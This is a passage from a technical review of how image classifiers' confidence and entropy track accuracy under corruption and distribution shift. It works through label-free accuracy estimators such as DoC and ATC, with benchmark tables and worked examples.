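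ECE limits how large that overconfidence can be. If a share s of all predictions falls into the highest confidence bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is at most ECE/s. For the transformer whose ECE was 2.7 points under motion blur at severity 5, if a fifth of its predictions were in the highest of 15 bins, above 93.3% confidence, the gap there would be at most 13.5 points. At least about 80% of those predictions would then be right. Under fog, the same network's ECE was 48.1 points, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

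Wang and colleagues plotted error against entropy on CIFAR-100-C and found that low-entropy predictions had lower error rates, but the plot doesn't separate the severities.

Averaging over many conditions can make low entropy look safer than it is under the worst ones. Suppose an entropy cut-off accepts 60% of predictions under mild corruption and 20% under severe corruption, and that 95% of the accepted predictions are right in the mild condition but only 60% in the severe one. With equally many images in both conditions, 86% of all accepted predictions are right. This average is high because most accepted predictions come from the mild condition, even though 40% of those accepted in the severe condition are wrong.

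Ovadia and colleagues removed every prediction below a confidence threshold and plotted accuracy on the rest as they raised the threshold. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the ordinary network at high confidence. The researchers also plotted how many predictions passed each threshold, using Gaussian blur at severity 3. Both plots matter because a method can be accurate on its confident predictions by being confident about very few images.

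The most accurate method overall may not be the most accurate on its high-confidence predictions. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved handwritten digits, a network trained by variational inference, with a probability distribution over its weights, made confident mistakes much less often than the other methods. It also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits.

### What an entropy cut-off allows

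EATA, a test-time adaptation method from 2022, learns only from predictions with entropy below 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. This cut-off is always 40% of the maximum possible entropy, ln C, but the levels of confidence it permits vary greatly with the number of classes.

| Number of classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, in nats | 0.92 | 1.84 | 2.76 |
| Confidence above which every prediction passes | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
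| Largest number of equally likely classes that passes | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Confidence of such a prediction | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

With 1,000 classes, a prediction that splits its probability evenly among 15 breeds of dog passes the cut-off, although its confidence is only about 7%. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets about one in 15 such predictions right, so the cut-off doesn't guarantee that most accepted predictions are right.

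Real networks may rarely divide their probability this evenly, in which case accepted predictions will be right much more often. But accuracy below the cut-off isn't fixed. Corruption could change the typical prediction from one dominant class to several with similar probabilities, and accuracy below the cut-off would then fall even if the network stayed calibrated. This matters less for a method that only needs useful training examples than for a system that acts on each accepted prediction.

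### Confident predictions that are mostly wrong

The ECE figures from Lehmann and colleagues are large enough to show where confident predictions became mostly wrong. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for almost every encoder under corruption, so we assume that all of an encoder's ECE, E, is overconfidence. Its average confidence is then a + E, where a is its accuracy. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, at least a share (a + E − τ)/(1 − τ) of its predictions must have confidence above any cut-off τ that is below E.

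Even if every right prediction passes the cut-off, the share of passing predictions that are right is at most

a(1 − τ) / (a + E − τ)

Average confidence can't exceed 1, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − ECE, where ECE is the expected calibration error. An encoder with an ECE above 0.5 is therefore wrong on most of the predictions it makes with confidence above 0.5.

The next table counts the encoders that pass this mark, using ECE averaged over the four datasets.

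| Encoders with ECE above 0.5, out of 16 | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Sensor noise | 1 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Motion blur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are likely to be too low, because confident predictions can also be mostly wrong when ECE is below 0.5. They still show that ECE passes 0.5 at very different severities. Under sensor noise, the random filters passed 0.5 at severity 1 and most encoders by severity 3, but Swin-Tiny, a small transformer trained on ordinary photographs, hadn't passed it at severity 5. TerraMind, which learned from satellite images, had an ECE of 0.90 at severity 5, so by the same argument, at most 10% of its predictions above any confidence cut-off up to 0.9 were right.

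At severity 5, cloud covers the whole image, and no classifier could recover much of what lies beneath it. A well-calibrated classifier would have low confidence on such images, so their difficulty doesn't justify the high confidence.

Very confident mistakes also occurred outside the worst conditions. Averaged over the corruptions and 15 of the encoders, 9.9% of all predictions were wrong, had confidence above 0.9, and came from images whose features had moved more than the median distance. This share was 14% for the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and 6% for those trained on ordinary photographs. These figures exclude confident mistakes on images whose features moved less, so the full shares are at least as high.

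### Why some mistakes have low entropy

Piórczyński and colleagues examined the 168 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly on clean photographs but incorrectly under Gaussian noise. Under noise, the model's wrong answer led the correct option by an average of 0.258. If this is a difference in probability, as the discussion of confidence suggests, noise often replaced the right answer with a fairly clear preference for a wrong one. If it is a difference in logits, the preference was slight, with odds of only 1.3 to 1.

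Noise caused 168 new mistakes, but accuracy fell by 14.8 points, or about 113 questions, so roughly 55 answers must have changed from wrong to right. The AUROC of 0.588 indicates that, over all 765 questions, the model still tended to be slightly more confident when it was right. The average lead on the new mistakes doesn't establish that the model was more confident in them than in its right answers.

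*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced the adaptation method DeYO, suggests that some low-entropy mistakes happen because a classifier relies on features that went with a class in training but don't at test time. Its test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In training, most birds appear on the matching background, so a network can learn to use water as evidence for a water bird.

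The paper divides the images into four groups by type of bird and background. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the quarter of predictions with the lowest entropy was right less often than any other quarter. Heat maps of the image regions behind very confident predictions show that the network relied mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong, which may explain this result.

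A linear classifier with two features shows how this can happen. One feature measures how much the bird's shape resembles a water bird's, and the other measures how much water is in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies both by 3 and adds them to get its logit for "water bird". An image with shape 0.9 and water 0.2 has a logit of 3.3, and so does an image with shape 0.2 and water 0.9. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.15 nats, but the second image probably shows a land bird in front of a lake. Entropy depends only on the sum, so you can't tell from it which feature the prediction came from.

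The paper also proves when learning from such a prediction does harm, in the sense of bringing the average logits of the two classes closer together. For a linear classifier that minimizes entropy, an image with features v and predicted class ŷ (+1 or −1) is harmful if

ŷ v · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

where m₊ and m₋ are the average features of the two classes in the test data. Suppose the average water bird scores 0.6 higher than the average land bird on shape but 0.6 lower on water, because the backgrounds are now reversed. The expression is then 0.42 for the first image and −0.42 for the second, so only the second is harmful. Nothing in the condition depends on entropy. To detect such cases, DeYO scrambles the object's shape and checks how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A small drop suggests that the prediction didn't rely on shape.

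Waterbirds doesn't test corruption, and the result comes from the group in which the network did worst. The paper notes earlier evidence that choosing low-entropy images works well on ImageNet-C. But it lists weather, along with background, among the features that can mislead a classifier in this way, so artificial snow or fog might sometimes mislead a classifier as water behind a land bird does. In the face images described earlier, the impulse noise that made a network predict higher ages may have resembled a feature the network had learned.

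### Why no severity works for every classifier

The evidence for each breaking point comes from different models and conditions.

| Breaking point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Satellite-image encoders in Lehmann and colleagues, from severity 1 under sensor noise and severity 2 under cloud, depending on the encoder |
| Missed target of 90% | The same encoders and conditions, since their confident predictions were right less than half the time |
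| Lost ranking | Nearly reached by Qwen2.5-VL-3B under Gaussian noise at severity 5, with an AUROC of 0.588 |
| Reversed ranking | Only within parts of the data: the least confident tenth for four encoders under noise or cloud, and the lowest-entropy quarter of one Waterbirds group, without corruption |

The formula for the odds shows why these points can't be predicted from a severity number. Accepted predictions are mostly right only if the acceptance ratio v/u is above e/a, and 90% right only if it is at least nine times e/a. The next table applies these conditions to error rates from the ResNet-50 above and the ImageNet transformer in the section on calibration.

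| Network and condition | Error rate | Ratio for 50% right | Ratio for 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, brightness, severity 1 | 24.7% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50, impulse noise, severity 5 | 93.0% | 13 | 120 |
| ViT-B/16, brightness, severity 5 | 22.4% | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B/16, contrast, severity 5 | 67.4% | 2.1 | 19 |

At severity 5, the transformer needs a ratio about seven times as high under contrast as under brightness. But it needs a lower ratio under brightness at severity 5 than the ResNet-50 does at severity 1. The range of ECEs among the satellite-image encoders suggests that networks also differ in the ratio they achieve at a given error rate.

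A stricter cut-off can often compensate, but it may leave few predictions. If the ResNet-50 had the invented classifier's ranking curve in both conditions, with an AUROC of 0.8, a cut-off that made 90% of accepted predictions right would accept 58% of images under mild brightness but only 1.6% under severe impulse noise. Finding the right cut-off for each condition would also require labels, or a reliable way to estimate accuracy without them.

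## Estimating accuracy from confidence without labels

The images a classifier sees after deployment usually have no labels. Three simple methods estimate accuracy on these target images using labelled source images from before deployment. None can work for every kind of shift, because unlabelled images don't determine accuracy, but on the corruption benchmarks some come much closer to the true accuracy than others.

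### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate takes the average confidence on the target images, Cₜ, as the accuracy:

estimated accuracy = Cₜ

By the identity given earlier, this is too high by exactly the overconfidence gap on the target.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction called the difference of confidences, or DoC. It starts from the accuracy measured on source data, Aₛ, and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target:

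estimated accuracy = Aₛ − (Cₛ − Cₜ)

The same formula can be written as Cₜ − (Cₛ − Aₛ), which is average confidence minus the overconfidence gap on the source. DoC is exact if corruption leaves this gap unchanged. But corruption usually widens the gap, so DoC should usually overestimate accuracy too, though by less than average confidence does.

A second version of DoC allows accuracy to fall faster than confidence. It needs labelled examples of other shifts, such as several kinds of noise at several severities. For each of them, one records the drop in confidence and the drop in accuracy, and then fits a straight line:

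drop in accuracy ≈ a + b · (Cₛ − Cₜ)

The line then converts the drop in confidence on a new, unlabelled set into a predicted drop in accuracy. Guillory and colleagues also tried this with the change in average entropy instead of the change in confidence.

### Average thresholded confidence

ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a count. It gives every image a score, either its confidence or its negative entropy, so that a higher score always means more certainty. It then takes two steps:

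1. On the labelled source images, choose the threshold t so that the share of images scoring below t equals the error rate.
2. On the target images, take the share scoring below the same t as the estimated error rate.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that DoC, ATC and temperature scaling all adjust a single number (an offset, a threshold and a temperature, respectively) until the estimated accuracy matches the measured accuracy on source data, then apply that number unchanged to the target data.

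### Ten source and ten target images

Suppose a two-class network classifies ten clean source images and ten corrupted target images. The table lists its predictions from most to least confident. The person making the estimate can't see the last column.

| Source confidence | Source outcome | Target confidence | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 | right |
| 0.98 | right | 0.96 | right |
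| 0.97 | right | 0.94 | wrong |
| 0.96 | right | 0.91 | right |
| 0.95 | right | 0.86 | wrong |
| 0.93 | wrong | 0.78 | right |
| 0.90 | right | 0.74 | wrong |
| 0.85 | right | 0.70 | wrong |
| 0.75 | right | 0.60 | right |
| 0.62 | wrong | 0.53 | wrong |

On the source images, accuracy is 80% and average confidence is 89%, so the network is overconfident by 9 points. On the target images, average confidence is 80% and the true accuracy is 50%.

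Average confidence gives an estimate of 80%. DoC subtracts the 9-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy of 80%, which gives 71%. For the regression version, suppose two labelled corruptions lowered confidence by 5 and 10 points and accuracy by 15 and 30. The fitted line has a slope of 3, so a 9-point drop in confidence predicts a 27-point drop in accuracy, to 53%.

For ATC, the source error rate is 20%, so two of the ten source images must score below the threshold, which can be set at 0.80. Five of the ten target images score below 0.80, so the estimated target error rate is 50%.

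| Method | Estimated accuracy | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 30 points |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 72% | 22 points |
| DoC, direct | 71% | 21 points |
| DoC, regression | 53% | 3 points |
| ATC | 50% | 0 points |

The second row uses a temperature of about 1.71, which lowers average confidence on the source to 80%. The source gap is then zero, so DoC subtracts nothing and gives the same 72%. ATC doesn't change either, because with two classes a temperature never changes the order of the images by confidence.

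I chose the numbers so that ATC would be exact. Any threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 fits the source images equally well, but a threshold of 0.76 would put only four target images below it and give an estimate of 60%. More labelled source images reduce this ambiguity. Garg and colleagues prove a bound on ATC's error for new data from the source, but not for shifted data. With 95% probability, ATC is off by at most 3.0 points if it has 10,000 labelled images and 9.4 points if it has 1,000.

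### Why a count can be right when calibration fails

At a threshold of 0.80, ATC in effect guesses that every image below it is wrong and every image above it is right. Four of those ten guesses about the target are mistaken. The images at 0.78 and 0.60 are right despite their low scores, and the images at 0.94 and 0.86 are wrong despite their high ones. The estimate is still exact because the two kinds of mistake cancel. In general:

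estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share wrong but above t − share right but below t

ATC sets the threshold so that the right-hand side is zero on source data. Its estimate stays accurate on the target data if the two shares remain equal, however large they become. In the example, each share doubles from 10% to 20%.

This is a much weaker requirement than calibration. If a network reports 0.99 where 0.80 would be justified, on both clean and corrupted images, average confidence badly overestimates accuracy, but ATC isn't affected because it uses only whether each image's score is above or below the threshold. ATC doesn't need a perfect ranking either; the AUROC on the target images in the example is only 0.72.

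Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one simplified setting, which resembles the problem of birds and backgrounds described earlier. A two-class linear classifier relies on one feature that always identifies the class and another that is correlated with it. The classifier is always right and scores above the threshold when the second feature agrees with the label, but makes some mistakes when it disagrees. The shift changes only how often the second feature disagrees with the label.

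Suppose the features disagree for 10% of the source images and the classifier gets 40% of those wrong. The source error rate is then 4%, and the threshold must be set so that 40% of those images score below it, though not necessarily the same ones the classifier gets wrong. If the features disagree for half of the target images, the error rate rises to 20%, and so does the share of images below the threshold. The same argument applies to any mixture of groups, as long as the number of images below the threshold matches the number of errors within each group.

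This suggests that ATC should do well if corruption mostly makes images behave like the harder clean ones, and badly if it creates confident mistakes that are rare in clean data. Noise in the two-cluster illustration creates such mistakes. ATC would estimate an accuracy of 92.3% there, hardly better than the 93.2% estimate from average confidence, when the true accuracy is 77.3%.

### How well difference of confidences works

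Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on 12 networks trained on ImageNet. They split the 19 corruption types into two groups so that they could fit and test the regression on different kinds of corruption. One group had the noise, weather and digital corruptions, and the other had the blurs and the four extra types. They also used natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

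The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. Average confidence and direct DoC need no fitting, so their figures depend only on the test data.

| Line fitted on | Tested on | Average confidence | DoC, direct | DoC, regression | Entropy, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weather, digital | Blur and spare types | 7.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Blur and spare types | Noise, weather, digital | 9.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
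| Noise, weather, digital | Natural shifts | 8.7 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural shifts | Noise, weather, digital | 9.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| Natural shifts | Blur and spare types | 7.5 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 18.6 |

Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed would have been off by about 33 points on the corruptions, so even average confidence removes most of the error. Direct DoC improved on average confidence in every row. Regression reduced the error further when it was fitted on labelled corruptions, but fitting it on natural shifts made the estimates for corruptions worse than direct DoC. The entropy regression worsened most. On blur and the spare types, it was off by 4.5 points when fitted on other corruptions and by 18.6 when fitted on natural shifts. The change in entropy or confidence that goes with a given loss of accuracy evidently differs between the two kinds of shift, and more so for entropy.

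DoC also made the estimates worse for two of the eight types in the second group, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues did not explain why. Confidence may already follow accuracy fairly well under these blurs, as it did under motion blur for the transformer described earlier, so a steeper line overcorrects. For natural shifts, DoC improved the estimates for every network except one whose training included two kinds of synthetic distortion. Guillory and colleagues suspect that labelled corruptions are a poor guide for a network that has learned to resist corruption.

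The correction takes little computation compared with the ensembles that did well in the calibration studies. With DoC, a single ResNet-101 gave better accuracy estimates than the average confidence of an ensemble of five ResNets. But the estimates tended to be further off when accuracy fell more, and on natural shifts nearly all of them were too high. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the regression fitted on corruptions was off by 39 points.

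### Garg and colleagues' tests of ATC

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, each with 19 corruption types at five severities, for 95 conditions per dataset. They also tested on ImageNet-C restricted to 200 classes. They included natural shifts too, such as new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, sketches, satellite photographs from later years and particular regions, microscope images of cells from new experiments, and handwritten or printed digits from other collections. They trained each network four times and averaged the results.

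The next table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The model is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, except on digits, where it is a small fully connected network. Each pair shows the error without temperature scaling, then the error after scaling on source data. DoC here is the direct version.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
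| CIFAR-10-C | 16.5 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 11.1 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 4.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 23.6 / 13.1 | 14.6 / 10.1 | 5.5 / 4.8 | 4.7 / 4.9 |
| ImageNet-C, 200 classes | 32.4 / 13.4 | 25.0 / 12.4 | 5.9 / 3.1 | 5.0 / 2.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 24.6 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 7.9 | 3.3 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 9.9 / 6.9 | 7.3 / 6.1 | 3.2 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural | 18.1 / 6.0 | 8.1 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.1 / 0.8 |
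| Satellite photographs | 33.5 / 12.8 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 3.1 / 2.7 | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Cell images | 7.9 / 4.8 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 4.4 / 4.5 |
| Digits | 21.2 / 14.8 | 20.2 / 14.6 | 5.0 / 2.4 | 3.1 / 3.5 |

On every corruption benchmark, both versions of ATC estimated accuracy more closely without temperature scaling than average confidence or DoC did with it. The advantage was smaller on some natural shifts, especially the cell images. Results for a ResNet were similar, and pretraining the network on ImageNet made little difference on CIFAR-10.

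The CIFAR-10 rows also show why DoC helps so little there. Before temperature scaling, it reduced the error of average confidence by 2.63 points on both the corruptions and the natural shift, and by 2.57 points on both for the ResNet. DoC subtracts one fixed number, the source gap, from every estimate, so the reductions would be equal if average confidence was always too high by at least that number. The source gap was probably about 2.6 points, while the average gap under corruption was 16.5.

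Average confidence correlates strongly with accuracy across the conditions of these benchmarks. Its error arises mainly because its values lie close to a different line from the one on which estimated and true accuracy are equal. Garg and colleagues fitted a line to each method's estimates. The line for ATC with entropy, after temperature scaling, was close to the line of equality, while the lines for the other methods were far from it.

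These errors are averages over all five severities, so the estimates can be much further off under strong corruption. In the extreme case, an average error of 4.2 points on CIFAR-10-C could come from an error of 21 points at severity 5 and perfect estimates at the other four severities. A user who expects heavy corruption therefore can't rely on 4.2 points as the likely error.

### Temperature scaling can help or harm ATC

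Temperature scaling greatly improved average confidence but had mixed effects on ATC. On ImageNet-C, it raised the entropy version's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points and lowered the confidence version's from 3.3 to 2.5. The pattern was the same for the ResNet, where the entropy version's error rose from 2.1 to 5.1 and the confidence version's fell from 3.3 to 2.6. But scaling improved both versions on ImageNet's natural shifts.

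With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which images fall below the threshold. For example, suppose one prediction over 1,000 classes has a confidence of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly, for an entropy of 0.54 nats. Another splits nearly all its probability 60 to 40 between two classes, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. The first is more certain by both measures. A temperature of 2 raises the first prediction's 999 small probabilities, so its confidence drops to 0.12 and its entropy rises to 6.44 nats. The second prediction barely changes, with a confidence of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, and is now more certain than the first by both measures.

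This explains how scaling can affect ATC, but not why scaling made the entropy version's accuracy estimates on the full ImageNet worse under corruption and better on natural shifts. Scaling may have lowered all of these estimates, which would improve those that had been too high and worsen those that had been about right. Mean absolute errors can't show whether this happened, because they don't distinguish estimates that are too high from those that are too low.

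### ATC in comparisons from 2026

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared ATC with older and newer methods on 18 benchmarks. They used several network designs, three random seeds and networks saved at different stages of training. The table gives some of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
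|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 8.1 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet-C, 200 classes | 8.0 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, natural | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 classes, natural | 12.5 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 21.3 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Digits | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| Average of all 18 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The ImageNet results agree well with those from 2022. ATC again estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did, and its confidence version did better than its entropy version on corruptions but worse on natural shifts. Confidence therefore looks like the safer score for corrupted images when there are hundreds of classes or more.

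On CIFAR-10-C, Garg and colleagues found ATC off by less than 5 points, but in the 2026 study it was off by 14, no better than average confidence. Both studies used a DenseNet-121 and the same 95 conditions. The 2026 study included partly trained networks, but this may not explain the difference, because Garg and colleagues report that their results also held for networks whose training they had stopped early. On digits, the better method differed between the two studies, although both took their target images from the same three collections. Average confidence was off by 21 points in 2022 and by 2 in 2026. The first study used fully connected networks and the second used convolutional ones, so ATC's advantage may depend on the network and its training as much as on the shift.

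ATC still gave the most accurate estimates when the training data were unbalanced. In their study of safe deployment, Li and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions and on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Across 190 corruption conditions and seven skin-lesion collections from other sources, ATC was off by an average of 4.4 points, versus 7.3 for temperature scaling and 10.4 for DoC.

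Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so one threshold can't suit both. Using a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points, and applying temperature scaling to each class first reduced it to 2.9. These refinements need enough labelled source images of every class, and they can't fully compensate for a large change in class proportions. When the test images came only from the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, tuning by class lowered the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

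ATC is still a standard baseline, even for data other than photographs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses it as one of its baselines for classifiers of radar echoes, but notes that ATC can stay biased when a shift changes how scores relate to errors.

The best of the newer methods had a lower average error than it in the 18-benchmark comparison, 6.5 to 6.7 points against 8.5, but they still use its threshold. FRAP, which Li and colleagues propose there, scores each image by how well the network's prediction agrees with a blend of that prediction and CLIP's. Averaging these scores gave an error of 10.0 points. Counting how many fell below a threshold set on source data gave 6.5, and the threshold helped on 15 of the 18 benchmarks. On CIFAR-100-C, one of the exceptions, it raised the error from 8.5 to 11.4 points.

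## Where confidence-based accuracy estimates fail

ATC's accuracy estimate stays correct under a shift only while there are as many confident mistakes as low-confidence correct predictions. An excess of confident mistakes makes the estimate too high, and a general loss of confidence makes it too low.

### Noise, low contrast and a shift in the two-cluster example

The two-cluster classifier from the section on proofs misclassifies 6.7% of the clean data. ATC therefore sets its threshold so that 6.7% of the clean features fall below it, at a confidence of 68%, or a distance of about 0.25 from zero. The table shows the results of applying this threshold to the three distortions.

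| | Clean | Noise | Low contrast | Shift by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 6.7% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Error estimated by average confidence | 6.7% | 6.8% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| Error estimated by ATC | 6.7% | 7.7% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| Wrong but above the threshold | 4.0% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 11.4% |
| Right but below the threshold | 4.0% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |

Noise increases confident mistakes nearly fivefold, while the share of hesitant correct answers stays at 4.0%. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) therefore misses 15 of the 22.7 percentage points of error. Under low contrast, hesitant correct answers outnumber confident mistakes, and ATC's estimate is twice the true error. In all three cases, ATC's estimate is at most about one percentage point closer to the true error than the estimate from average confidence.

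ATC's estimate becomes less accurate with more noise. At triple the original spread, the true error is 31%, but the estimate falls to 6.0%, slightly lower than on clean data.

Mixed test sets can hide these failures. If half the images were noisy and half had low contrast, the true error would be 14.7% and ATC's estimate would be 10.8%. ATC would be off by only 4 points overall, even though it is off by 15 points on one half and by 7 in the opposite direction on the other.

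### A changed feature range

Garg and colleagues' theorem about a reliable and an unreliable feature, described in the previous section, gives conditions under which the balance holds. The reliable feature is uniformly distributed between γ and c for positive images and between −c and −γ for negative ones, and the unreliable feature is +1 or −1. The classifier adds the two features with fixed weights, and the reliable feature's weight must be positive.

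If the weight on the unreliable feature is also positive, only the images whose features disagree help set the threshold, so the guarantee is weaker than it would be if all the labelled images did. If the features disagree for 10% of 10,000 source images, the theorem guarantees that ATC's estimate is within 7.1 points of the true target error with 95% probability.

The theorem requires the range of the reliable feature to stay the same. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the upper limit c shrinks. Suppose both weights equal 1 and the reliable feature runs from 0.2 to 2.2. A positive image with disagreeing features has a logit equal to its reliable feature minus 1, so the classifier gets it wrong if that feature is below 1, as it is for 40% of the group. ATC's threshold covers logits between −0.4 and 0.4, or reliable features from 0.6 to 1.4, which is also 40% of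 the group.

| Upper limit of the reliable feature | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error among disagreeing images | 40% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| ATC's estimate for them | 40% | 67% | 60% | 43% |

Shrinking the range to 1.4 does not hurt ATC's estimate, because mistakes and low scores become more common at the same rate. Below 1.4, the range excludes some of the low-confidence correct answers that had balanced the high-confidence mistakes. At 0.9 it excludes all of them, and ATC misses more than half of the errors in the group.

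A corruption might have this effect on photographs if it weakened an object's outline but left the background colour intact. The accuracy estimate is too high here because the classifier comes to rely on a second, misleading feature. In the low-contrast column above, the estimate was too low because the classifier had only one feature, and weakening it lowered confidence without causing mistakes.

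### New kinds of a known class

In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC's accuracy estimates had the largest average errors on BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet classes into broader ones. A network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on breeds it has never seen. The correct label is still "dog", and the photographs may be clear.

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for a DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling. Each figure is an average over 99 test sets, 95 of them corrupted, so the two figures in a pair differ only in whether the kinds of object are familiar to the model.

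| BREEDS task | Average confidence, known / new kinds | ATC with confidence, known / new | ATC with entropy, known / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 3.9 / 10.3 | 4.2 / 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 / 26.3 | 7.8 / 14.3 | 7.6 / 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 / 26.1 | 4.0 / 14.5 | 4.2 / 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.1 / 29.9 | 10.2 / 20.1 | 10.3 / 18.3 |

ATC's accuracy estimates were off by more than 10 points on new kinds in all but one case. Entropy was a better score than confidence on all four tasks, although confidence had been better on the full ImageNet-C after temperature scaling.

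Labelled examples of corruption don't fix the problem. Garg and colleagues fitted the regression version of DoC on labelled images with known kinds of shift, then applied it to new kinds. Its accuracy estimates were off by 8.6 to 18.1 points. On three of the four tasks, it did worse than ATC, which used no labels from shifted images. The line relating lost confidence to lost accuracy was clearly different for known and new kinds of shift, so the same drop in confidence corresponded to different drops in accuracy.

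Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured this difference directly in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks on broad categories and tested them on known and new kinds. They also applied the 15 standard corruptions to images of the known kinds, interpolating between severities to find where each corruption lowered accuracy as much as the new kinds did. With accuracy loss matched, the losses of confidence can be compared. The results below are for a ResNet-50.

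| Test | Accuracy, known → new kinds | Average confidence, known → new | Confidence lost to new kinds | Confidence lost to corruption, same accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 10.8 points | 18.6 points |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 8.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 16.2 points | 23.1 points |
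| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 3.8 points | 8.3 points |

Confidence fell by roughly 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost under corruption, and by 0.3 to 0.4 points for each point lost on new kinds. It therefore follows accuracy better under corruption, but it falls too slowly in both cases. On the 25 ImageNet categories, direct DoC would estimate accuracy on new kinds at about 80%, which is 19 points too high.

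A correction fitted on corruption would still underestimate the drop in accuracy on new kinds. Averaged over the four tests, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and accuracy by about 28. New kinds lowered confidence by 9.9 points, so the same ratio predicts a drop in accuracy of about 16 points, which is about 12 points less than the actual drop.

Su and colleagues didn't test ATC, but they found that confidence also became worse at ranking correct predictions above mistakes. Its AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on new kinds, except on iNaturalist, where it fell by 0.05. Temperature scaling fitted on known kinds lowered ECE on new kinds from 21.7 to only 17.8 points for the ImageNet categories, but from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist.

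Images of new kinds are also hard to detect. A confidence cut-off that flags 5% of images of known kinds flagged only 12–16% of images of new kinds, and only 6% on iNaturalist. Flagging images by their distance from the training features did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels learns to treat all dogs alike, so it doesn't separate unfamiliar breeds from familiar ones.

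Variety in the training data reduced the problem. Among the 25 ImageNet categories, predictions on new kinds were most overconfident in categories with few known kinds and stayed well calibrated for "dog", which had 117. In a controlled test with a fixed number of images per category, raising the number of kinds from one to four lowered the gap in ECE between known and new kinds from 31 to 23 points.

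Pretraining also helped confidence track accuracy. A network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes lost 14.5 points of confidence on new kinds, compared with 11.2 for one trained from scratch, with almost the same loss of accuracy. The difference between new kinds and corruption was also much smaller. The main results come from networks trained from scratch, so they may exaggerate this difference for the pretrained networks now in common use.

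### High error rates and concentrated predictions

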